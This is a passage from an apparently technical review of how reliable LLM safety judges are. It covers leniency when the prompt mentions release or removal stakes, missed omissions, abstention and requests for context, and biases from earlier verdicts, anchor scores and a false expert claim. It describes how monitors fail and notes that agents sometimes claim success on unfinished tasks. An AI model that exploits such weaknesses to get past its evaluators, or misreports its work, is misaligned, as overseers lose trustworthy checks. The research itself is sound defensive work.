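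All three prompts made the judges more lenient on average. The researchers had expected this from the threat of removal, but they had expected the prospect of release to make judges stricter. The paper reports that the share of UNSAFE labels fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the prompt. The largest fall it highlights is 9.8 points, from 33.1% to 23.3%, when DeepSeek-R1-32B judged subtly harmful responses after reading that high scores would lead to release.

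The average effect is probably smaller than that. The reported averages are meant to cover two safety benchmarks, but five of the nine match the results for one benchmark alone. Averaging the paper's full results for both benchmarks gives falls of 0.3 to 2.6 points. All nine of these averages still point towards leniency, but 16 of the 72 individual comparisons point the other way. The judge and prompt that produced the 9.8-point fall produced a 2.4-point rise on the second benchmark.

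The stakes may not have caused the shift. The prompts that mentioned consequences had an extra paragraph, headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", that the baseline prompt lacked. An irrelevant paragraph of the same length might have had a similar effect, which would also explain why threats and rewards shifted the judges in the same direction. Some of the change was also an improvement. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B labelled 10% of the clearly safe responses UNSAFE without the added paragraph and 7.3% with it.

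Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for any mention of the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. But a keyword search can miss a paraphrase, and this one may not have worked properly, because its keywords included "production", "permanently" and "consequence", which we would expect to appear occasionally by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The experiment didn't include any leading commercial models, so we don't know how large the effect is on current judges. The safest course is to leave the consequences out of the judge's prompt.

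### What a clinical note leaves out

A judge may catch one kind of error and pass another. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied judges that compare a medical consultation's transcript with a note written from it. They built 495 pairs of an intact note and a flawed copy. In 293 pairs the copy left out a fact, and in 202 it added or altered one.

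Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of an ordinary judge, varying what it had to check, whether it gave a score or a yes-or-no answer, and how many times it ran. The judges gave the flawed copy a worse verdict in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts, counting ties as half. For omissions, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The researchers suggest that omissions are harder to catch because they leave nothing in the note to check against the transcript.

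Asking the judge to look for missing information made it flag more notes of both kinds, including intact ones. Running it eight times or having a program rewrite the prompt didn't solve the problem either. It helped much more to turn the search for omissions into a series of specific questions:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second check removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by how serious it would be to omit them.
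3. The judge decides, for each fact, whether the note contains it.
4. A model takes a second look at only the facts marked absent.
5. A program flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

The researchers also tested a single prompt that tells the judge to list the facts and then check them, with room to reason first. The table compares both methods with ordinary judges:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
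|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, yes or no, asked about omissions | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary judge, score, asked about omissions | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Five-step method | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The second look in step 4 can only withdraw flags, so it may reduce false alarms but can't find an omission that step 3 missed. Most of the improvement seems to come from the separate verdicts. On a smaller set of pairs, giving an ordinary judge the list of facts raised its score on omissions from 57% to 63%. A simpler method that checked each fact separately, with no second look, reached 79%.

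How the program combines the verdicts also affects how many bad outputs pass. One missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. With false alarms held at 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while flagging any note with a critical fact judged missing caught 20.6%.

Even the better, five-step method misses most omissions. It flagged none of the 57 notes in which the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. It was also worse than ordinary judges at spotting added or altered facts, so a team would need a second judge for those. On real notes from commercial products, it flagged 52% of those with a confirmed omission but also 22% of those in which reviewers found no error.

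The ordinary judges ran without built-in reasoning, and most of the tests used one family of models. Turning on reasoning for one of these judges raised its score on omissions from 57% to 67%, so current judges with reasoning on may do better than the main results suggest.

The dose rule in the first view works like the fact list because it specifies which omissions the judge should look for in the answer "Yes, you can take two".

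### Judges that are too strict

In other studies, judges were stricter than people. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven gave lower average scores than the human graders, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points below the human average. On English essays, all 11 judges tested were stricter than trained raters.

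Severity also changed between versions of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than its predecessor did. A team that changes judges could mistake such a shift for a change in the outputs. Correlation with human scores wouldn't reveal it, since shifting every score by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged.

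A judge can be strict on average and still lenient towards the worst work. On the Portuguese essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the graders marked too harshly. Sunkavalli checked four sets of English essays in a way that avoids this problem, and found the same pattern in two sets, no pattern in one and the reverse in the other.

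Two judges with almost the same accuracy can also make opposite kinds of errors. On the hard subset of computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 59.2% accurate and GPT-5 was 58.1% accurate. Claude accepted 90.7% of the successful runs and caught 45.5% of the failures, while GPT-5 accepted 43.0% and caught 64.6%. Across all 27 judges on the full benchmark, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. Failed runs were more common than successful ones, but if the judges had erred at the same rate on both, the ratio would have been only about 1.3 to one. Sun and colleagues trace much of the leniency to judges relying on the agent's own account, which may claim success when the task isn't finished.

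A judge that hesitates to apply a label can be strict or lenient, depending on what the label means. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) asked models to label conversations in which users seemed to misunderstand what a chatbot could do, in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 11 of the 23 labels that most human annotators applied and added only 1 in the 217 places where they applied none. Claude Opus 4.7 missed 4 and added 5.

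Sonnet was strict in that it applied a label only when the evidence was clear. If the labels had marked safety violations, the same caution would have made it lenient, so it is misleading to call a model lenient without naming the task. Leniency can also depend on who wrote the output. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) found that four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other model families did.

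### How to measure leniency

The most direct measure is the true negative rate, but estimating it well requires enough bad outputs. With 100 bad outputs, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. If only 5% of outputs are bad, a team would have to label about 2,000 at random to find 100 bad ones.

Planting errors in good outputs is much quicker. The test should also include the original versions, since a judge that rejects everything would catch every planted error. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured how often judges reacted to deliberately broken responses. The median for LLM judges from 2026 was 93%, which is good evidence that current judges don't generally overlook errors.

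A judge that sometimes changes its verdict at random will seem to notice some errors by luck and to miss others. The paper corrects for this with a formula that can be rearranged as

share of errors overlooked = (*s* + *c* − 1) / (2*c* − 1)

where *s* is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the error is planted and *c* is the share that stay the same when the judge simply runs again. If *s* is 20% and *c* is 90%, the judge really overlooks 12.5% of the errors.

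The team should calculate the true negative rate separately for each type of error, because an average can hide a type that the judge usually misses. For medical advice, the types might include a wrong dose, a missing limit and a contradiction of something the user said earlier. If a test contained equal numbers of wrong doses and missing limits, a judge that caught 90% of the wrong doses and 10% of the missing limits would average 50%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, so the test should include some real failures.

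The team can test the effect of stakes by running the judge on the same items with no added text, with an irrelevant paragraph, and with a paragraph about consequences. The team should also rerun each prompt to measure noise, as in the swap test.

### Why a second round misses confident mistakes

A second round can correct only the items that reach it. Suppose a set of replies includes 100 dangerous ones, and the first round rejects 25 of them, requests context for 15 and confidently passes the other 60. Even if the second judge sees more dialogue and never makes a mistake, the system will catch only 40 of the 100.

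Escalating more readily helps only if the judge is less confident about its wrong passes than its right ones. All 14 of Jain and colleagues' judges missed the same quarter of invalid feedback, so escalating items on which judges disagree would not have caught it. Judges may also rarely abstain when given the option. Philipp and colleagues let nine judges abstain when they lacked the expertise to decide, and seven did so in at most 0.51% of evaluations.

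A team can estimate how many confident passes are wrong by having people check a random sample of them using the full dialogue. If the judge in the example also passes 864 good replies, about 6.5% of its confident passes are dangerous, and a sample of 200 would contain about 13 of them. The team could then correct its totals, but most of the dangerous replies would remain among the passes nobody checked.

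The team can catch more of them by replacing the judge's general sense of doubt with specific questions, as Fox and colleagues did. The judge would answer whether the reply names the product and whether it states the limit, and a program would escalate the item if either answer was no. "Yes, you can take two" would go to the second round however confident the judge was. But "Yes, you can take two of the iron tablets, and never more than two a day" would pass both checks, even if the user had already taken eight that morning.

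## Whether judges ask for context when they need it

The second view works only if judges request context when the excerpt leaves out a fact that decides the label. A judge can fail by giving a verdict without that fact (a missing request) or by asking for more context when the excerpt is enough (a needless request).

A team can measure both errors by showing the judge each item twice, once with the turns that decide the label and once without them. The share of cut items that the judge labels anyway shows how often it fails to ask for context it needs, and the share of complete items on which it asks for more shows how often it asks needlessly. The team needs both figures, because a judge that always asked for more context would never fail to ask when it should.

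Accuracy on the cut items can't replace these rates. In the earlier example of 100 users, a judge that saw only "Yes, you can take two" and always answered SAFE would be right 90 times, even though it should have asked for more context all 100 times and never did.

### Deciding too early and abstaining needlessly

A judge can sometimes still decide an item after a turn has been removed. For example, "Yes, take the whole bottle at once" is dangerous advice about almost any medicine, so a judge that asks which medicine it was is requesting context it doesn't need.

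*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) defines this distinction precisely using clinical scoring systems, which add up points for a patient's risk factors and compare the total with a threshold. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with a common heart rhythm disorder. It gives two points for a previous stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more. A total of two or more means high risk. If a record shows diabetes and high blood pressure, the patient is at high risk whatever the record omits. If it shows only diabetes and doesn't mention strokes, the total could fall on either side of the threshold. A case is undecidable only when the lowest possible total is below the threshold and the highest possible total reaches it.

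The researchers wrote 94 cases for 16 scoring systems, some complete and some with facts removed. Eight models had to answer "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine", and each model was tested only on the systems whose rules it had explained correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the incomplete cases. The cautious prompt told models to reason step by step and to choose "Unable to determine" when uncertain.

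| Model | Decidable, plain prompt | Decidable, cautious prompt | Undecidable, plain prompt | Undecidable, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 85 | 11 | 57 |
| o3-pro | 97 | 97 | 34 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 86 | 57 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 100 | 43 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 93 | 57 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 | 62 | 64 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89 | 89 | 32 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 72 | 62 | 69 |

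Every model was right on at least 93% of complete cases. On incomplete cases, the models decided too early much more often than they abstained needlessly.

Across all models and prompts, better performance on undecidable cases tended to go with worse performance on decidable ones (rank correlation −0.45). With the cautious prompt, however, six of the eight models improved on undecidable cases by 11 to 46 percentage points and did no worse on decidable ones. Only Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 improved on the former but did worse on the latter. These results don't support Watanabe and colleagues' conclusion that reducing premature judgments "inevitably" increases needless abstention. Each figure comes from only about 20 to 32 cases, so small losses could have gone unnoticed, but the correlation seems to reflect differences between models more than a trade-off that every model must make.

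When the prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning, the models made 125 errors. In 102 of them, the model filled in a missing fact with a plausible value and based its decision on that value. A judge makes the same mistake when it assumes "two" means two vitamin tablets.

### When the decisive evidence is gone

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues tested both errors in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence gathered by annotators. They mixed the evidence for each claim with passages about other claims, then removed the relevant evidence. The systems they tested, including single judges and a procedure with several roles, still gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been right, because a model can remember facts about a well-known claim. Judges would probably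 make this kind of error more often when the gap is less obvious, since here nothing left in the prompt concerned the claim.

When the relevant evidence was present, a larger judge reached fewer correct verdicts than a smaller one from the same family (156 against 186). The larger judge declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. A larger judge may therefore ask for context more often without being better at recognizing when it needs it.

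Training a model to reason may also make it less likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. For some maths and science questions, the study used the paired method, asking the same question with and without the context it needed.

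Two open models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. They often invented the missing context, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally made them even less likely to abstain when they should have.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and they were answering questions, which may differ from judging someone else's answer. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning did help in ClinDet-Bench, where all eight models got better at recognising undecidable cases, GPT-5.2 by 46 points and the others by 3 to 11. Training that rewards a model for reaching an answer may therefore discourage abstention even though asking the model to reason can help. A team should measure both kinds of error with the reasoning settings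 it plans to use.

### Choosing a side when the evidence conflicts

A judge can also have all the evidence and still lack grounds for a definite verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave judges 285 AVeriTeC claims with the annotators' evidence and four possible answers: SUPPORTS, REFUTES, CONFLICTING and NOT_ENOUGH_INFO. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. AVeriTeC labels the evidence as conflicting, but a panel of three judges answered REFUTES with an average confidence of 0.96.

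Xu then tested four newer judges one at a time. The table shows how often each chose SUPPORTS or REFUTES when the dataset's label was one of the other two:

| Judge | Evidence conflicts (150 claims) | Evidence is missing (35 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% |

Xu calls the two rates comparable and concludes that the problem isn't specific to conflict. That fits Mistral Small 4, but GPT-5.6 Terra did much better when evidence was missing. On a second dataset, the judges chose a side on 24% to 38% of conflicting claims and 38% to 48% of those with missing evidence. The conflicts in that dataset came from joining Wikipedia sentences written before and after an edit, so choosing the newer version may sometimes have been right. Xu switched off or minimised the judges'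 built-in reasoning in both tests.

The judges made these errors even though the prompt favored the CONFLICTING label. The prompt listed four situations that call for the label, gave three examples that use it, and instructed judges not to label a conflict as REFUTES. With a short prompt that only named and briefly described the four labels, the judges chose a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims.

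The paper contradicts itself on whether the detailed prompt also caused more false conflict labels. One passage reports fewer of them under the short prompt, while another reports fewer under the detailed prompt. The first passage matches the paper's table, which shows changes relative to the detailed prompt. If the first passage is right, the detailed prompt prevented 23 to 57 wrong choices of side, depending on the judge, but added 2 to 15 false conflict labels.

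To find out whether the judges had overlooked the conflict, Xu asked each one again in a fresh prompt that didn't mention a verdict. The judge had to say whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, and quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of its 44 errors and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of its 45, about two thirds each. On claims where they had correctly chosen a side, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two judges failed a check Xu had set in advance, because they often missed conflicts they had earlier labelled CONFLICTING themselves.

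Many of these two judges' errors, then, weren't failures of reading. But the new question pointed them to the conflict, so their answers to it don't show that they had noticed the conflict when they gave their verdicts.

All these rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels being correct, and Xu did not manage to re-validate them. Two reviewers began an audit with 20 claims. One found three conflicts and the other found two, with none in common. So some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings of claims that have no single right label.

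### Separate labels for missing and conflicting evidence

A second round can supply missing evidence, but it may not help when the evidence conflicts, because the judge already has both sides. For example, a user might first write that the tablets are vitamins and later that the box says "prescription only, one a day". A judge with the full dialogue already has all the available text, so another round would waste tokens.

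A single label such as CANNOT_DECIDE doesn't show whether the dialogue never states a fact or contains statements that contradict each other. The program that handles the verdicts needs this distinction to select the next step, which could be fetching more text, passing the item to a person, or applying a rule such as treating unresolved conflicts as unsafe. The second round of the protocol should therefore replace CANNOT_DECIDE with a separate label for each case.

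The first round can offer the same two labels. Unlike Xu's judges, a judge that sees only an excerpt lacks complete evidence, so if it finds a conflict there, it should check the full dialogue once in case the user corrected the mistake later.

### How an extra label changes answers

Giving judges a label for requesting context can cause needless requests. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested three small commercial models on logic questions whose answer was always true or false. With "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. Adding "Triangular" or "Cerulean" instead had almost the same effect. One model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

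Ling and colleagues then repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, this time without the option to abstain. The models were right about 66% of the time. The paper concludes that they could answer these questions but had indicated that they couldn't, which overstates the result. A model that could answer a third of them and guessed true or false on the rest, getting half of those right, would also score about 66%. Perhaps two thirds of the abstentions reflected real uncertainty, even though the questions had answers.

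The effect was small on questions that already had four options, and weaker in larger models. Choosing between SAFE and UNSAFE resembles answering a true/false question, so a team that adds NEEDS_CONTEXT as a third label should expect some needless requests. These requests do little harm in a two-round system, as the example with 1,000 items showed.

Judges can also do the opposite and never use the label. Rao and Callison-Burch let their judges answer CANNOT_ASSESS when checking chemistry answers and chatbot replies against yes-or-no criteria. The label's definition included the words "use rarely", and no judge chose it for any of the 1,225 pairs of an item and a criterion, though perhaps none of the pairs needed it.

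The same study also has the best evidence that a judge can abstain when it should. On other criteria, the judges could answer "Cannot assess / not applicable". One criterion asked whether a chatbot recovers from its errors, which doesn't apply if it made none. Five crowd workers had rated each of 25 dialogues and could also mark the question as not applicable. The decision model Jev tended to put more probability on that answer when more workers had chosen it (rank correlation 0.62). Jev abstained on all 7 dialogues that at least two workers had marked as not applicable, on 7 of the 8 that one had marked, and on 3 of the 10 that none had.

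This is a good sign, but it comes from one criterion and few dialogues. The judge had the whole conversation and had to recognise that the question didn't apply, which is easier than recognising that an excerpt has left something out. Jev was wrong on all 8 dialogues it did rate.

### Stated requests and confidence thresholds

Since judges often fail to ask, the protocol's other trigger, a confidence threshold, matters too. The two catch different errors:

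| What happens in the first round | Stated request | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The judge notices a gap and says so | Escalates and names the missing fact | Escalates only if confidence falls |
| The judge is unsure but doesn't identify a gap | Misses it | Escalates |
| The judge fills in the missing fact and feels sure | Misses it | Misses it |
| The judge confidently chooses one side of a conflict | Misses it | Misses it |

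Xu's three-judge panel was almost as confident in its errors as in its correct verdicts. Its average confidence was 0.902 on the 28 conflicting claims where it wrongly chose a side and 0.933 on the 78 claims where it chose the correct one. Withholding verdicts with confidence below 0.90 would have stopped 12 of the 28 errors, but also 13 of the 78 correct verdicts.

Xu concludes that no threshold usefully separates the two groups. This is too pessimistic for a system that rechecks stopped items, because rechecking a correct verdict doesn't lose it. But 16 of the 28 errors would still have passed without a recheck. Token probabilities were even less useful. When gpt-oss-120b wrote its reasoning before its verdict, the probability of the chosen label never fell below 0.9999, including on its 57 errors.

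Checking the evidence separately can catch some errors that confidence misses. In another run, Xu had one of the panel's own models, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each claim into parts and say whether the evidence for each part was mixed. It flagged 13 of the panel's 28 errors, along with 21 of 100 claims whose evidence pointed one way. Combining this kind of information with confidence ranked the errors better than confidence alone, so using both as triggers for showing more context seems worthwhile.

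A team with several judges should also have the program escalate an item if any one judge asks for context, even if the majority doesn't. In 13 of 27 errors by Xu's panel, one of the three judges had declined to choose a side and the other two outvoted it.

### Asking what is missing before asking for a label

These results suggest that the prompt should make the judge look for gaps before it considers a label. "Is anything missing?" is too broad, because something is always missing from an excerpt. The judge should say what the missing fact is and whether it could change the label. The prompt could set three tasks:

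1. For each fact that the rubric names as decisive, quote the words in the excerpt that state it, or write NOT_STATED.
2. For each fact marked NOT_STATED, give the label that would apply if the fact were harmless and the label that would apply if it were dangerous.
3. If the two labels are the same for every such fact, return that label. Otherwise return NEEDS_CONTEXT and name the facts that could change it.

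"Yes, you can take two" doesn't name the product. The judge should ask what it is, because the label would be SAFE for vitamins and UNSAFE for the prescription drug. The judge can label "Yes, take the whole bottle at once" without knowing the product, because it would be UNSAFE for either one.

A program should check the third task. In one experiment, Xu had four judges list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. For three of them, the share of conflicting claims on which they chose a side fell by 8 to 11 points. But GPT-5.6 Terra also labelled more one-sided claims CONFLICTING (20%, up from 9%), and in 18 of its 27 remaining errors it had listed evidence for the other side and then ignored it. If the judge gives two different labels in the second task and still returns SAFE, a program can detect the contradiction and escalate the item.

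Strict rules can be too sensitive, though. When Xu let a program derive the verdict from the separate check of the evidence, accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 39%. The list of decisive facts has to be short. A clinical score has a handful of items, but almost any medical advice could be dangerous given some unknown allergy or illness, so a judge that considered every possibility would request context for every reply. But a short list can leave out the fact that matters, such as how many iron tablets the user has already taken.

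The prompt should also define NEEDS_CONTEXT and include instructions for when to use it, without adding that it should be rare. In Xu's tests, a definition of CONFLICTING and an instruction not to turn conflicts into REFUTES helped all four judges. The longer list of situations and the worked examples clearly helped only the two open-weight judges.

### A test with real dialogues

The case for this wording is inferred from studies of fact-checking, medical scores and logic puzzles. None of these studies tested whether a safety judge asks for a conversation turn that has been hidden from it. Missing context may be harder to notice in a dialogue, because an excerpt can read naturally without the missing turn, or easier, because a phrase like "two of these" points to something earlier.

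A team could test whether a judge asks for context when it needs it with about 200 dialogues in which people have identified the turn that decides the label. The judge would see three versions of each dialogue: the complete one, one without the decisive turn, and one without an irrelevant turn of similar length. It should ask for context only in the second version. Two people should confirm that the label can't be decided from the second version, and some of the dialogues should look complete without the decisive turn, as the one about iron tablets does. With 200 dialogues, the estimate of how often the judge fails to ask when it should would have a margin of error of at most 7 percentage points.

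The team should run the test three ways: with a plain third label, with the three tasks above, and with only SAFE and UNSAFE plus a confidence threshold. In the example with 1,000 items, two rounds matched the accuracy of the full dialogue only if the judge asked for context on about 74% of the items that needed it. Only two of the eight models did better than that on ClinDet-Bench's undecidable cases, both with the cautious prompt. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, got 38% of the decidable cases wrong. Newer judges may do better. If they still fall short on dialogues, even with the best wording, the team should show them the full dialogue from the start, unless the extra text causes more errors than it prevents.

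## Whether the full dialogue corrects verdicts or distorts them

The full dialogue may contain the message that decides the label, but most of it is irrelevant to the label. In the iron tablets example, the judge needs to see "I've had eight already this morning". The same dialogue might include several careful answers from the chatbot, the user's remark "you're always right about this", and a score left over from an earlier safety check. None of these affects whether two more tablets are safe. If any of them changes the verdict, the judge has a context bias. A single sentence can cause this bias, so it is a separate problem from the loss of accuracy on long inputs.

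Researchers measure context bias by holding the item fixed and changing only what surrounds it. The right label stays the same, so any change in the verdict beyond ordinary noise comes from the surroundings. Studies have done this for three kinds of material:

| Possible source of bias | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of earlier turns | A short item, such as a piece of code | Whether earlier answers about other items were mostly "yes" or mostly "no" |
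| Earlier verdict or score | A text to rate | Whether the prompt includes a low score from an earlier round |
| Claim by someone else | A record of an AI agent's work | Whether the prompt includes an expert's supposed conclusion |

### A history of other verdicts

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) gave 12 models 63 short items and asked whether code was ready for production, a forum comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each model judged each item ten times in a fresh conversation and ten times after each of several scripted histories. Each history contained 5 to 50 questions about other items and their answers, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

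A history changed the majority verdict in 15.3% of comparisons. The figure was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Chance differences between two sets of ten runs can explain only a small part of these changes, because without a history the model gave the same answer every time in about 88% of comparisons. Five earlier questions had about as much effect as fifty. In a test with two small models, the position of the one-sided answers in a long history made no difference.

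Conversation history shifted verdicts most on items where a model was inconsistent without that history, by 13.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.1 points on items where the model was always consistent. A confidence threshold sends these doubtful items to a second round. If that round continues a conversation in which the judge has already assessed other items, the bias will be strongest on the items where the team most needs a careful verdict.

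The direction of the shift is less clear than its existence. Temkit describes it as a shift towards "no", but the study's formula and figures imply the opposite. By that formula, "no" answers fell by 11.3 points after mostly-"no" histories and 10.1 points after evenly split ones, while "yes" answers rose by 5.3 points after mostly-"yes" histories. Taken at face value, every kind of history made the models more likely to say "yes", and mostly-"no" histories did so more than mostly-"yes" ones.

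Another part of the study supports this reading for the two small models. Without a history, each gave "yes" a probability of about 13% or 14% on the code items, and this probability rose after every history tested. Their score in the position test was about −0.36 or lower, which can't mean that "yes" became 36 points less likely, because its probability was too low to fall that far.

The histories also contain verdicts on other items, whereas the dialogues a safety judge reads are mostly ordinary conversation. When Temkit replaced the earlier judgments with 50 factual questions, such as the capital of France, the average shift shrank from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Ordinary conversation may therefore distort verdicts less than past judgments do. But factual questions have no emotional tone, so this result doesn't show how a judge reacts to a friendly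 or hostile user.

### Past cases and their outcomes

A history of past cases contains both facts and decisions, and these can have opposite effects. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. Their models decided refund and warranty requests under written policies. This task differs from grading model outputs, but both involve applying a rubric to a case.

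One customer asked for a refund on a game they had bought 9 days earlier and played for 3 hours. The policy guaranteed refunds only below 2 hours of play and left other requests to the company's discretion. Without past cases in the prompt, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request once in six tries. When the prompt included three similar cases recorded as DENY, it never approved the request. When the researchers changed only those three labels to APPROVE, it approved every time.

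Across 65 requests that were close calls for this model, approval rates were as follows:

| Decisions recorded on the three past cases | Facts of those cases support approval | Facts of those cases support denial |
|---|---|---|
| All APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| All DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Recorded approvals raised the approval rate by about 42 points on average compared with recorded denials. But when the prompt left out the decisions, cases that deserved approval lowered the approval rate by 26 points compared with cases that deserved denial. This may be because a customer who had played for 3 hours looks like a weak case next to three who had played for less than 2 hours.

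That comparison could be a sensible way to find what a request lacks, so the researchers checked it against human annotators' verdicts. The facts lowered approval by about as much on requests that people would approve (25 points) as on those they would deny (23 points), so the effect was not just a correction towards the right answer. Even correctly labelled cases distorted the results, since both kinds left approval below the 55.1% the model gave without past cases.

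A similar contrast could affect a safety judge, since a borderline last reply might look safe beside earlier replies that were plainly dangerous. This would fit the more literal reading of Temkit's figures, in which a run of rejections made approval more likely. But when Yao and colleagues had DeepSeek decide three clear cases earlier in the same conversation, the contrast was only 9 points and could have been due to chance.

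The effect of a recorded decision also depended on how similar the past case was to the new one. It fell from 43 points to 9 when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, while the effect of the facts stayed at 22 points. An earlier verdict on the same item might therefore have a strong influence.

### An earlier score for the same item

An earlier score can be useful evidence if a good judge gave it. To test its effect when it carries no information, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, showed judges random scores as if they were genuine. Eight judges rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance, under three conditions:

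- The prompt contained no information about earlier attempts.
- The prompt described the text as a revision.
- The prompt described it as a revision and added an attempt number and a prior score between 0 and 3.99.

The table compares the third condition with the first. The standardised effect, Cohen's *d*, is the change in the mean score divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Judge | Change in mean score | Standardised effect | Change in acceptance rate |
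|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 points |

Two of the strongest judges in the test had the largest drops in score, so weakness doesn't explain the pattern, although all these models are old by now. Claude's drop is also the least certain, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 1.14 points.

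The prior score may not be the only cause, because the third condition also added the attempt number. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 further on one piece of creative writing, chosen because it had shown a strong effect. The mean score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt described the text as a revision, and 4.36 with a prior score. The new score was nearly the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the judge may have responded mainly to the implication that someone had already rejected the text. On a summary about relativity, however, each extra point on the prior score raised the new score by about 0.27.

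Kapetanovic and colleagues used the same summary to test two remedies, again with GPT-4.1. With the ordinary prompt, the score dropped by 0.43 points. Asking for a step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63. With an explicit warning to disregard prior scores, the drop was 0.46, although the judge's scores no longer depended on how low the prior score was.

The warning worked better on a task with labels. The researchers took 219 marketing messages that a company's classifier had labelled correctly and showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for each. Its accuracy was 68%, compared with 76% when it saw no label. With the warning, its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the wrong label. One text and one set of messages aren't enough to tell when a warning will work, so leaving out the earlier score is safer.

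### When the judge can check the claim

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge is harder to mislead when it can inspect the evidence itself. Four judges that could run code, query databases and open files had to decide whether AI agents had completed their tasks. Separate programs supplied the correct verdicts for comparison.

Each judge first assessed every item three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with one sentence added to the prompt, claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite of the judge's majority verdict. This false claim overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some verdicts would probably have changed without it, since a majority of three is still somewhat noisy.

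In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived but still failed the agent, deferring to the supposed expert. Three models compared each harmful change with the judge's original run. They classed 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful changes and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's as this kind of error, where the judge reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. The two open-weight judges more often stopped looking too soon or invented evidence.

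The Claude judges also changed their verdicts more often in runs where they investigated for longer. They may have spent longer on harder items, so this doesn't show that investigating made them easier to mislead, but it suggests that telling a judge to look more carefully won't be enough.

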